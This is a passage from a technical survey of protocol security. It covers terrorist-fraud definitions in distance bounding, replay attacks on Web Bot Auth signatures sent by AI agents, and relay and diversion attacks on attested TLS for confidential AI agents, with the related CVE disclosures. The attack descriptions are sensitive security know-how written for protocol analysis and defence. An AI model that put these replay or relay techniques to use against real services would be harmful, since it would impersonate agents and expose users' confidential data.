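Fischlin and Onete also offer a compromise definition, which compares the accomplice with an ordinary mafia-fraud attacker. After the prover stops helping, the accomplice tries to impersonate him by mafia fraud, using whatever she has kept. If she is more likely to succeed than the best attacker who never had help, the prover has given away something of lasting use, and the original attack does not count against the protocol. In the example, her chance is 0.3 and the unaided attacker's is 0.0001, so the attack is excluded. They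 recommend this definition for uses such as transport tickets, and the stricter simulator-based one for electronic passports and voting.

Ioana Boureanu, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa and Serge Vaudenay set two thresholds instead. A protocol is (γ, γ′)-resistant if any collusion that succeeds with probability at least γ lets the accomplice pass alone later with probability greater than γ′. The example meets this condition if γ′ is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5. In a later version, the accomplice may gather information over several assisted sessions before she tries alone. Vaudenay then added a condition called soundness, borrowed from proofs of knowledge. It requires that some algorithm can reconstruct the key from what the participants near the verifier saw in a fixed number of successful sessions.

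Mauw, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Collusion Security and Distance Bounding*, do without probabilities. They use a symbolic model, which treats cryptography as unbreakable and examines the possible sequences of events in a protocol. A protocol has post-collusion security if its security claims hold in sessions that begin after the collusion is over and all earlier sessions have finished. For terrorist fraud, the relevant claim is that the prover is near, given that neither his key nor the verifier's has leaked. The condition for resistance is then:

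help makes the claim false ⟹ the claim can also be false after the help has ended

The designer therefore wants post-collusion security to fail, because its failure is what deters the prover.

Toro Pozo, one of Mauw's co-authors, illustrates this with a small made-up protocol. The prover encrypts a random number m with the shared key and sends it to the verifier. The verifier then sends a nonce and times the reply, which the prover computes from the nonce, m and his name. To help an accomplice, the prover has to reveal m. Because the verifier contributes nothing to m, the accomplice can resend the same encrypted message in any later session and answer every new nonce. He can therefore impersonate the prover indefinitely, even though the prover never reveals his key.

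Bogner, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, build a similar test into their definition of terrorist fraud for protocols that exchange quantum states. The accomplice keeps everything she has at the end of the assisted session, then tries a second session with fresh nonces and no further contact with the prover. The help is "non-transferable" if her chance of passing is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the security parameter, here the key length, grows. Only non-transferable help counts as terrorist fraud, so the example does not count, because a constant 3 in 10 chance of passing is not negligible.

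### Errors in the early proofs

By 2013, Vaudenay knew of only two protocols with proofs of security against distance fraud, mafia fraud and terrorist fraud. Fischlin and Onete developed one, and he developed the other, SKI, with Boureanu and Mitrokotsa. He compared the two and found errors in Fischlin and Onete's results and drawbacks in both protocols.

He first objected that Fischlin and Onete's compromise definition uses the success rate of "the best mafia-fraud attacker" as its benchmark, and that this rate has no fixed value unless the definition sets exact limits on the attacker's computing time and number of attempts. An attacker can always do slightly better by also guessing the key and checking the guess against what the attacker observes.

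A more serious problem concerned a modified Swiss-Knife protocol. In the original, the key is both the input to the pseudorandom function and the difference between the two registers, which makes security hard to prove. The modified version uses a separate secret, y, for that difference. Fischlin and Onete offered a proof that it met their compromise definition.

Vaudenay showed that the second secret removes the deterrent. The prover can give his accomplice the first register and y, and compute the closing message himself, so she is certain to pass. Later, y is almost useless to her because the closing message depends on the other secret, x. Her chance in a mafia fraud is still 1/2 per round, the same as without y. Vaudenay concluded that either the proof was wrong, since it omits the closing message, or the definition did not capture terrorist fraud.

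Fischlin and Onete had also designed a protocol that meets the strict simulator condition by adding a back door. A prover who sets a special flag and sends a string close enough to y may pass by echoing the challenges. Honest provers never use this back door, which is meant to let anyone who has received enough help to pass once, and so knows most of y, pass again. Vaudenay found that some of their acceptance probabilities were wrong, and he proved the protocol secure with corrected ones.

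But any attacker can try the back door with a random guess. With 144 rounds and a verifier that tolerates errors in a tenth of them, the back door raises the chance of mafia fraud from about 2⁻⁸⁰ to about 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 260,000. Getting back to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes 724 rounds. Fischlin and Onete acknowledged that their scheme weakens other protections to gain its resistance to terrorist fraud.

SKI uses three possible challenges instead of two and has no back door. An accomplice who can answer all three challenges learns one bit of information about the key, and after roughly as many assisted sessions as the key has bits, she can reconstruct all of it. This satisfies Vaudenay's soundness condition, but it only weakly deters a prover from helping once, since doing so reveals just one bit of information about a 128-bit key.

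SKI also needs many rounds. With the same tolerance for errors, limiting an attacker's chance of success to about one in a million takes 76 rounds for man-in-the-middle attacks, 163 for distance fraud and 531 for collusion. Vaudenay judged that neither protocol offered good security with a practical number of rounds.

### Automated analysis of published protocols

Toro Pozo tested 26 protocols and variants with the Tamarin Prover, using the definition based on post-collusion security. He found 19 vulnerable to terrorist fraud, including Hancke-Kuhn and both tested versions of Brands-Chaum. Three protocols for contactless cards were also vulnerable: Mastercard's relay resistance protocol, the proximity check in NXP's MIFARE Plus cards, and PaySafe, a proposed relay-resistant version of Visa's system. In each case the prover gave his accomplice only what was needed to answer the timed challenge.

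Only three of the other seven also resisted mafia fraud, distance fraud and distance hijacking. These were Swiss-Knife, the DBPK protocol by Laurent Bussard and Walid Bagga, and one by Jason Reid and colleagues. In all three, a prover cannot help an accomplice without disclosing the shared key. Toro Pozo lists a further protocol, Hitomi, as vulnerable in his table but as resistant in his discussion.

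Three of the remaining four protocols were open to mafia fraud, so an attacker could pass the distance check without collusion. They count as resistant to terrorist fraud only because they are as insecure after collusion as before it. The fourth stopped mafia fraud but not distance hijacking. A claim that a protocol resists terrorist fraud therefore means little unless the protocol also resists the other attacks.

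The good result for Swiss-Knife does not contradict Hancke's attack with damaged registers, because symbolic models treat all the fast rounds as a single exchange and so cannot represent a register that is correct in most positions and wrong in a few. The Swiss-Knife result applies to a channel without noise.

Automated tools also have difficulty with the many ways a prover might help. Proving a protocol resistant requires ruling out all of them, whereas finding one that works is enough to show that it is vulnerable. Toro Pozo acknowledges that Tamarin cannot rule them all out, so it may fail to prove a resistant protocol resistant. He calls incorrect an earlier automated study's finding, by Tom Chothia and colleagues, that Hancke-Kuhn is resistant. Debant and colleagues also criticise that study's definition for modelling the colluding prover badly. They proved that, under mild conditions,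 the prover has a single best strategy and checking one arrangement of at most four participants is enough. This allows ProVerif, another automated tool, to do the analysis.

### What the deterrent costs

Making the session data reveal the key only deters collusion by provers who don't want to be impersonated. *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol* (2017), which introduced the TREAD protocol, explicitly assumes that rational provers should refuse to help people who can then impersonate them freely. But a prover who trusts his accomplice completely, or whose key expires tomorrow, has little to lose by colluding, and the verifier cannot tell the resulting session from an honest one.

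How a prover can collude also depends on his control over the device. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues distinguished between provers who fully control their device and provers who cannot observe or alter what it does. A prover with a sealed card cannot read its registers and send the contents to an accomplice, but he can still lend the card.

In TREAD, the deterrent can also put honest provers at risk. The prover signs two random numbers, encrypts them for the verifier, and computes his fast replies from them. An accomplice who receives the signed numbers can replay them in later sessions, which should deter the prover from helping. But every verifier also receives signed numbers that can be replayed. Toro Pozo found that, in the version with public-key encryption, a dishonest verifier could re-encrypt them for another verifier and pass as the prover, even if the prover was far away. TREAD's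 designers had assumed that verifiers were honest. The attack fails in the version with symmetric encryption because the dishonest verifier does not have the key that the other verifier expects.

Toro Pozo proposed two repairs to Mastercard's protocol. The simpler one adds the reader's nonce and the card's signature on its own nonce to the card's timed reply. The card can compute the signature in advance, so signing does not slow the reply. This repair stops distance fraud and distance hijacking but not terrorist fraud. In the other repair, the card sends its nonce and a value computed from the reader's nonce and from the card's nonce combined with its long-term key. An accomplice who can produce both parts of the reply can work out the key. However, this repair also removes the card's nonce and timing figures from the data the card signs at the end of the payment, which is a larger change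 to the standard.

Toro Pozo recommends the simpler repair where terrorist fraud is not a critical concern. That seems reasonable for payments, since a cardholder who helps an accomplice is usually spending his own money. But an employee who lets a stranger into a restricted office puts his employer at risk, and may value his key less than his employer does.

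## Signed web requests from AI agents: Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, the main scheme for recognising agents on the open web, relies on signatures and has no timed step, because timing over the internet is too imprecise to show whose agent is making a request. The agent signs its requests, and the website checks each signature against a public key that the agent's provider has published.

Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their User-Agent string or their IP address. The User-Agent string is a line of text in which a program names itself, and any other program can copy it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, points out that cloud providers share addresses among customers and reassign them over time, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date.

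Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network and filters traffic for the websites behind it, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The IETF set up a working group that October. On 1 September 2026 the group adopted a draft by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, the latest version found. The draft may still change before it becomes a standard.

### How an agent signs a request

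Programs request web pages using HTTP. A request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form, and an address made up of a domain, a path and sometimes a query string. It also has headers, which are lines of extra information, and it may have a body, such as the contents of a form. An IETF standard from 2024, RFC 9421 on HTTP message signatures, lets the sender sign chosen parts of a request, which it calls components. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adapt that standard for agents and other bots:

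1. The agent's provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, normally a file at a fixed path on a domain it controls.
2. For each request, the agent lists the components it will sign. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a hash that identifies the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It signs all of this together.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. Signature holds the signature itself, Signature-Input lists the components and the other details, and Signature-Agent gives the address where the verifier can find the key.
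4. The website, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the directory unless it already has a current copy. It picks the key that matches the hash and checks the signature and the times.

The signature has to cover the domain that the request is going to, so a request signed for an airline fails at a bank. It also has to cover the agent's entry in the Signature-Agent header, so an intermediary cannot swap in a different directory. The other components are optional, and they determine how much someone could do with a copied signature:

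| Components covered | What a copied signature is still valid for until it expires |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any request to the same site |
| Domain and method | Any address on the site, with the same method |
| Domain, method and path | The same path, with a different query string or body |
| Method and full address | The same address, with a different body |
| Method, full address and a hash of the body | The same method, address and body |

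If a shopping agent signs only the domain, someone who copies the signature from a fare search can attach it to a booking. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which leaves plenty of time to do this. The security company Castle reproduced on its blog a signed request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, dated August 2025. Its signature was narrower, covering the method, path and domain, and was valid for one hour.

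The draft leaves the wider coverage optional because it creates practical problems. Some intermediaries reorder the query string to make caching easier, which invalidates a signature over the full address. An agent that signs a hash of the body must hold the whole body in memory before it sends anything. Weak signatures also take less data to send when headers are compressed, since an agent that repeats the same signature on one connection can send it once and refer back to it, but must send each new signature in full. Meunier and Major advise against saving bytes this way, because anyone who sees a repeated signature can reuse it as a credential.

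The agent normally signs before the website has sent it a nonce or anything else, so only the agent's own timestamps show that the signature is recent. The agent can include its own nonce, but this helps only if the website keeps track of which nonces it has already accepted. A website may also refuse a request and require a new signature with a nonce, which adds a round trip.

### What a valid signature proves

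According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. The draft also leaves out delegation and the authentication of human users. Of the four claims an identity check might support, a valid signature therefore supports only the claim that a particular key signed the message, and it ties that key to a web address.

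The party that signs a request may not be the one directing the agent. Notte, a company that hosts browsers for automated tasks, signs every request in a customer's session with its own registered identity. The browser service in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore also signs with its own key, although Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. If one customer misbehaves, a website that sees only the shared identity has to block all of them or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, which act for millions of people but hide the individual user from the website. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, November 2026) reports that websites can now act on one account behind a shared agent through a "Hashed User ID".

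An agent can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up a new one. The draft is not designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. The signature is therefore more useful for admitting known agents than for keeping out bad ones. A dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned, and the draft warns websites against inferring anything from a missing signature, because most web requests have none.

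Two parties can sign the same request. In the draft's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs first, and then the browser signs the request and the agent's signature. The browser must also sign every component that the agent signed. Otherwise, someone could move both signatures to a different request and the browser's would still be valid. Two valid signatures show only that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

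### Matching keys to addresses

Anyone can copy someone else's public key into their own directory. Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare raised this as an impersonation risk at the working group's meeting on 4 November 2025, according to the IETF's minutes. A key alone therefore does not identify a web address, although copying a key does not let anyone sign with it.

The September 2026 draft requires verifiers to look up each key by both its directory's address and its hash. Meunier and Major describe an attack on verifiers that use only the hash. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in his own directory, and an airline's website fetches and stores it. He then signs a request with that key but names a well-known travel company's directory in the Signature-Agent header. The website finds the key by its hash, confirms that the signature is valid, and attributes the request to the travel company.

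The travel company can neither detect nor stop this. The website never fetches the company's directory, so changing or removing the keys there has no effect. If the website instead looks up the travel company's address and the stranger's key together, it finds no match and fetches the company's directory. The stranger's key is not there, so the website must not credit the request to the company.

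The draft identifies an agent by the address of its directory rather than by its key, so the provider can replace keys without losing the agent's reputation. To replace a key, the provider publishes the old and new keys together for a while, then removes the old one.

A directory can also carry signatures made with each of the keys it lists and covering the directory's domain. These show that the publisher holds the private keys. The draft recommends them but doesn't require them when a verifier fetches the directory itself. Cloudflare requires them when a provider registers a bot, so that nobody can register a copy of someone else's directory as their own.

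### Replay between hosting providers

*Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, a set of slides by Hoyland and Patton for the IETF's 124th meeting in November 2025, describes two ways an intermediary can reuse a signed request. Both work because the request contains everything the signature covers, so anyone who can read the request can send it again.

In the first, the attacker is a forward proxy, which passes on requests for the agent's side. The slides give the example of a VPN provider that keeps a signed request and sends it again later. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, because a VPN that only carries encrypted traffic could not read the signature. A nonce stops this attack because the website records it when the first request arrives and rejects the second request for reusing it.

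A nonce does not help in the second case, where the attacker is a reverse proxy, an intermediary that receives requests for the website. Many websites use more than one hosting provider or content delivery network, each of which can answer requests for the site's domain. Suppose the airline's website uses Providers A and B, and a shopping agent sends a signed request to A. A has to decrypt the request to handle it, so if A is dishonest, it can send a copy to B. The copy has the same domain, method, address and body, so the signature is valid whichever of these it covers. B has never seen the nonce, so it accepts the request as the agent's.

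The two providers could share a list of nonces, but Hoyland and Patton point out that Provider A is already lying, so it would leave the nonce off the list.

The roles here are similar to those in mafia fraud, with Provider A as the attacker between the agent and Provider B, although Hoyland and Patton do not compare the attack with distance bounding. Provider A has an easier task than the accomplices in the jeweller's shop because it does not need to act while the agent is connected and can wait until shortly before the signature expires.

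Hoyland and Patton asked the working group whether such replays matter, and described a hypothetical website that charges bots $0.02 per request. A malicious provider could run up a bot's bill by replaying its requests. If two providers both reject repeated nonces, Provider A can replay each request to Provider B once. An agent that sends 100,000 requests to Provider A would then owe $4,000 instead of $2,000. If Provider B does not check nonces, Provider A can replay each request repeatedly until the signature expires.

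The agent's operator would pay for these requests despite doing nothing wrong, and the signatures would appear to show that the agent sent them. The operator would have only its own logs to dispute the bill. In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of a system that charges crawlers per page request.

### Tying the signature to the connection

*HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding* (Hoyland and Patton, 2025) proposes to fix this with channel binding. Once a TLS connection is open, the software at each end can derive, or "export", further secret values from its keys. An exported value is the same at both ends, differs from one connection to the next, and is unknown to anyone else. The proposal would add @ekm, short for "exported keying material", to the components an agent can sign. The agent includes the exported value in the data it signs but does not send the value, and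 the verifier derives it from its own end of the connection.

In the airline example, the agent signs the value for its connection to Provider A. When Provider A replays the request, Provider B checks the signature against the value for its own connection to Provider A:

EKM(agent, A) ≠ EKM(A, B)

The signature therefore fails. Provider B does not need a record of earlier requests and does not have to trust Provider A.

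An honest forward proxy that decrypts traffic causes the same mismatch. If the agent's company sends all its traffic through such a proxy, the agent signs the value for its connection to the proxy, and the website checks the value for the proxy's connection to the website:

EKM(agent, proxy) ≠ EKM(proxy, website)

The website therefore rejects a genuine request that nobody has replayed.

Hoyland and Patton's draft allows the party at the end of the agent's connection to pass the exported value to the verifier over a trusted channel. That could work between a website and its content delivery network, which already have a contract and a secure connection. It is much harder with a proxy on the agent's side that the website has never dealt with. The slides present this as an unsolved problem.

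The repair also requires TLS 1.3 and software changes. Many programs that handle HTTP deliberately hide the details of the TLS connection from the application, so an agent may have no easy way to obtain the exported value. The agent also needs to know in advance whether a website can check the new component, because a website that can't will reject the signature.

### Alternatives and the case for proxies

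The slides list two alternatives. One is RFC 9729, an IETF standard for authenticating to a website without revealing to outsiders that the site accepts logins, which already has the client sign a channel binding. The other is a draft that would let a client prompt the server to request a TLS certificate and indicate which authorities have vouched for the client. At the November meeting, Brian Campbell also suggested client certificates, which he considered less burdensome than the proposals before the group. All of these tie the proof to a single connection, so they have the same difficulty with a proxy that decrypts traffic.

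In a message to the IETF's HTTP working group, Benjamin (2025) objected to combining the two approaches. He wrote that HTTP message signatures are complicated because they have to stay valid when intermediaries re-encode a request. A signature tied to one connection cannot stay valid through an intermediary, so the complexity is unnecessary. He suggested something closer to RFC 9729.

Patton agreed that RFC 9729 had the security properties he and Hoyland wanted. But the Web Bot Auth group was leaning towards message signatures because they were easier to implement and worked through proxies. He thought an optional channel binding for agents and websites that didn't need proxies might be the easiest to get adopted.

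Meunier and Major's draft gives practical reasons for this preference. A signature inside the request passes through intermediaries and needs no change to either side's TLS software, and websites can check it with tools that already read HTTP headers. Rijo reports that in most deployments a proxy in front of the website checks the signature, which also lets many websites share one copy of each agent's keys. The website must then trust the proxy's report that the signature was valid.

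The group did not settle the question at the November meeting. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals after several participants asked to define the problem first. Some doubted that websites should identify bots at all. Daniel Gillmor said that a consumer organisation's bot could not check what prices an anonymous shopper would see if it had to identify itself. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect websites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, July 2026) proposed a system that limits how many requests bots make without tying a request to a specific sender. This could protect a website from overload, but it would not show an airline whose agent is making a booking.

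### Replay in the September 2026 draft

The September 2026 draft does not include channel binding. It acknowledges that someone can replay a signed request and relies on the expiry time and covered components to limit how long the replay works and what it can reach. It refers to RFC 9421 for nonces and lets each verifier decide whether to require and check them.

The draft's only advice on replay between hosting providers is that a proxy "SHOULD NOT replay signatures against other reverse proxies used by the origin", meaning the website. In IETF documents, "should not" is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. The advice is addressed to the provider that would carry out the attack. It makes replaying requests a form of misbehavior, but it gives the second provider no way to detect a replay.

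Checking nonces is also difficult in a large network, where two servers might receive copies of the same request at almost the same moment. To reject the second copy, the servers have to check and record each nonce in a single step across the whole network. They also have to limit how many nonces they keep and for how long.

As of August 2026, Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation recommends including a nonce but states that Cloudflare neither validates it nor keeps a database of nonces it has seen. It advises agents to use short expiry times instead, and suggests that a minute is often enough. The first of Hoyland and Patton's attacks, which a nonce could stop, therefore remains possible at Cloudflare until the signature expires. A minute gives an attacker much less time than a day, but a program can still send many requests in a minute. Very short expiry times also cause honest requests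 to fail when clocks disagree or the network is slow.

The draft warns against other practices that would weaken the signature, such as issuing one signature for many requests. A website may check a signature once and then give the agent a session credential, to avoid checking a signature on every request. That credential is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, so the draft advises against letting it outlast the signature or allow more than the signature covered.

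The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can only remove the key from its directory and wait for verifiers to fetch a new copy. In the draft's example, verifiers may keep their copy for a day, so a thief could go on using the key for that long. Shorter storage times would help, but verifiers would have to fetch directories more often. The draft also has verifiers keep their stored keys when a directory is unreachable, so that a provider's outage doesn't invalidate all its keys at once.

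### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore now sign at least some of their requests. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google says it signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS records (which link an address to a domain name) and User-Agent strings.

Meta appears to have started signing some requests in October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports an observation by Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that detects bots for websites. From around 12 October, Segura saw signatures on some requests from Muse, Meta's assistant that browses and shops for its users, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Meta had not announced the change. Relatively few requests were signed so far, so DataDome still used other methods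 to identify the rest.

On the verifying side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network but requires providers to register their key directories first. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for Web Bot Auth. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same signatures.

These systems do not all follow the same version of the draft. The September 2026 version requires a Signature-Agent header that labels each address with the signature it belongs to, so that a request can carry several signatures. According to its August documentation, Cloudflare accepts only the older, unlabelled form. Google's guide describes the labelled form, so going by the documentation, Google's signed requests would fail Cloudflare's check.

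Cloudflare is also experimenting with ways to recognise an agent behind an intermediary. The intermediary would name the agent's operator in the Forwarded header, and a website that allows that operator would then admit the request. Cloudflare calls this "transitive trust" and would apply it only to intermediaries it trusts. Unlike channel binding, this would work through honest proxies, but the website would depend on Cloudflare to judge which proxies are honest.

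## Attested TLS: proving which program is at the other end

A signature on a web request identifies a key but not the program that used it. Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with attestation evidence, which is a statement signed by the hardware about which code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A client can then check the program at the other end before sending it anything confidential.

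Suppose the travel company runs its shopping agent on a rented cloud server, and a traveller's phone has to send the agent a passport scan. The agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole operating system and hides its memory from the cloud provider. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. The phone is the TLS client and the verifier, and the agent is the TLS server and the prover, whereas in Web Bot Auth the agent was the client.

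### How evidence joins the handshake

Attestation evidence has a field that the program inside the TEE can fill with any value. The hardware signs this value together with the measurement of the code, without interpreting it. To tie the evidence to a connection, the program fills the field with a value specific to that connection, and the client checks that it matches the value at its own end. The strength of this form of channel binding depends on which value the program uses.

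The program can use only values that exist when the hardware signs, and a TLS 1.3 connection produces its secrets in stages:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ in its first message, ClientHello, along with a nonce.
2. The server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ in its reply, ServerHello. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from gˣ and gʸ. From it and the two messages they derive handshake traffic secrets, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
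3. The server sends its certificate, which contains its public key. It then sends CertificateVerify, a signature over the messages so far, and Finished, which confirms that both sides saw the same messages.
4. The client sends its own Finished. The two sides encrypt everything after that with application traffic secrets, which they derive from gˣʸ and all the messages up to the server's Finished.

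*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs into three groups by when the hardware signs the evidence. Designs in all three groups require changes to the application.

| When the hardware signs | What else has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | How authorities issue certificates | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | The TLS protocol | Diversion and relay |
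| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Evidence made before the handshake cannot contain a nonce from the client, so an attacker may be able to replay it. If the evidence is made during the handshake, the agent waits for the client's first message, requests fresh evidence from the hardware and normally sends it inside the certificate. The two sides can instead complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange evidence over the encrypted connection.

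### Seven bindings and three levels

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, accepted for the ESORICS 2026 security conference) analyses evidence generated during the handshake. Its example is a confidential AI agent that exchanges data with another agent or with an orchestrating program. The paper extends an existing model of TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a tool that searches a symbolic model of a protocol for attacks. A companion draft for the IETF, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), explains that researchers can test a different binding in this model by changing one parameter, the content of the spare field.

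They tested each binding against three goals:

- G1 (level 1) ties the evidence to the shared secret gˣʸ.
- G2 (level 2) ties it to the client's handshake traffic secret.
- G3 (level 3) ties it to the client's application traffic secret.

Each goal has the same form. If the client accepts a piece of evidence ev on a connection with secret k_C, and the server produced ev for a connection with secret k_S, then the secrets must be equal:

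client(ev, k_C) ∧ server(ev, k_S) ⟹ k_C = k_S

In a relay, the client's and server's secrets differ because the client shares one secret with the attacker and the attacker shares another with the server. Sardar and his co-authors proved that G3 implies G2 and G2 implies G1, so a binding that fails G1 fails all three. The traveller needs G3 because the application traffic secret encrypts the passport scan, while the client's handshake traffic secret encrypts only the client's Finished message.

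Each of the seven bindings uses one or more of four values: the client's TLS nonce, the client's attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key. Every ClientHello contains the TLS nonce, while the attestation nonce is a separate random value that the client sends for attestation. Both sides derive the early exporter from the ClientHello alone.

| Content of the spare field | Where it is in use |
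|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, original design |
| Client's attestation nonce | No example given |
| Early exporter | No example given |
| Server's public key | No example given |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No example given |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated design |
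| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft on attestation in TLS |

None of the seven bindings prevents relays. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to the IETF, reported that every binding analysed by then failed even G1. The researchers later added the combination of attestation nonce and early exporter, which binds less than the last binding in the table and so can do no better. Relays remain possible because no binding contains a secret shared by the two ends. An attacker on the network can see the nonces and the rest of the ClientHello, and the public key is not secret.

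Sardar et al. propose adding a cryptographic binder to the handshake and changing CertificateVerify to use it. This meets G1 and G2 but not G3, because the server has to send its evidence before its Finished message, and the application traffic secret depends on that message. Sardar believes that evidence made during the handshake cannot reach level 3 on its own without breaking other properties of TLS.

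In the model, a server attests itself to a client that is not authenticated. The results therefore do not cover an agent that attests itself as a client, for example to an airline's website.

### The two published relays

In the first relay, the evidence contains only the client's TLS nonce. The phone has connected to the attacker instead of the agent. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine agent and returns the fresh evidence it receives. The phone accepts the evidence, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker, who needs no stolen key. As in mafia fraud, both the verifier and the distant prover are honest and unaware of the attack, although Sardar and his co-authors do not make this comparison with distance bounding.

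In the second relay, the evidence contains the server's public key. The attacker can still obtain evidence from the genuine agent, but also needs a copy of the matching private key to sign CertificateVerify. With that copy, the attacker can complete the handshake, and the phone receives genuine evidence containing the right key.

Every binding that includes the server's public key depends on the private key staying secret. This applies to Contrast, Cocos AI's old design, and Meta's updated design.

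### Diversion attacks

In a relay, the evidence comes from one machine and the client's data goes to another. In a diversion attack, the client reaches the wrong machine, which supplies the evidence itself. Muhammad Usama Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura analysed diversion in an earlier paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

Sardar had described two such attacks to the IETF's TLS working group in February 2025. The first works even if the hardware and the attestation are perfect. The IETF draft then under discussion replaced the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. A client trying to reach a particular bank could therefore confirm that the other end was running the expected software, but not that it belonged to the bank. An attacker could redirect the client to another machine running the same software.

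The second attack uses a machine whose attestation key has leaked. The attacker can sign any measurement with that key, and so can run different software and still pass the client's check. One compromised machine anywhere is enough until the manufacturer revokes that machine's certificate.

Sardar recommended using both an ordinary certificate, which names the server, and evidence, which describes its software. An attacker would then have to break into the particular machine the client wants. However, CertificateVerify can prove possession of only one key, so the server needs another way to prove that it holds both. Someone trustworthy also has to install the long-term key in the confidential virtual machine.

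The relay analysis used a model in which the researchers had already fixed diversion, and it still found relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) blurred this difference by describing the new results as diversion attacks, although the seven bindings and the vulnerability number it mentioned came from the relay analysis.

### Disclosure, advisories and repairs

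The researchers first reported the relay problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI, which makes software for running AI workloads in TEEs, publicly acknowledged the problem on 27 February. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 26 March as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI had rated it 7.8 in its advisory.

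According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affected Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, despite a complete redesign in version 0.7.0. No patch was available when the entry appeared, only advice for reducing the risk, such as updating the firmware and checking every field of the evidence.

The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Sardar reports that Tjaden Hess told him the reviewers had not used formal methods. Sardar also found that Meta's original design did not show that evidence was fresh, because it lacked a separate attestation nonce.

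More advisories and withdrawals followed in the summer of 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype on 22 July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast on 29 July, and Cocos AI published two more on 16 August, both rated 9.1. One concerned code that could accept evidence from AMD hardware with the spare field empty or missing, in which case nothing tied the evidence to the connection. Privasys, another maker of attestation software, published its first advisories on 3 September. The next day it archived its in-handshake code and moved to evidence made after the handshake.

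The 14 published entries in the September draft cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. The draft lists the original Cocos AI flaw three times, as the vendor's advisory, the CVE and the European Union's record. It also includes a Contrast advisory about policies that failed to detect some substituted software images, which is a different problem from a relay.

In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. A later record, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), dated 27 September, implies that version 1.16.0 has a fix. On 9 October, two Privasys flaws received CVE numbers and a critical rating. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) covers Privasys's client libraries before version 0.5.0, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) covers Privasys's software for confidential virtual machines. Privasys's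 September advisories for the same two products had rated the problem 7.4, which is high but not critical.

### How much the leaked key matters

Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accepted the analysis but stressed in *TLS and TEEs* that their protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE. An attacker would have to break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the network connection. Cocos AI generated a new key pair for every connection and combined the public key with the client's fresh nonce, so an attacker would have to steal the private key during that handshake. The developers still agreed that a protocol should not depend entirely on one assumption.

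Sardar and colleagues argue that keys can leak in more ways than this suggests. An operator may generate a key elsewhere and load it into the TEE at runtime, or a bug in the program may reveal it. A virtual machine restored from a copy may generate the same random key twice. They also point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they do not claim it has compromised any attested TLS product. Attackers may also read a key directly from memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host do this.

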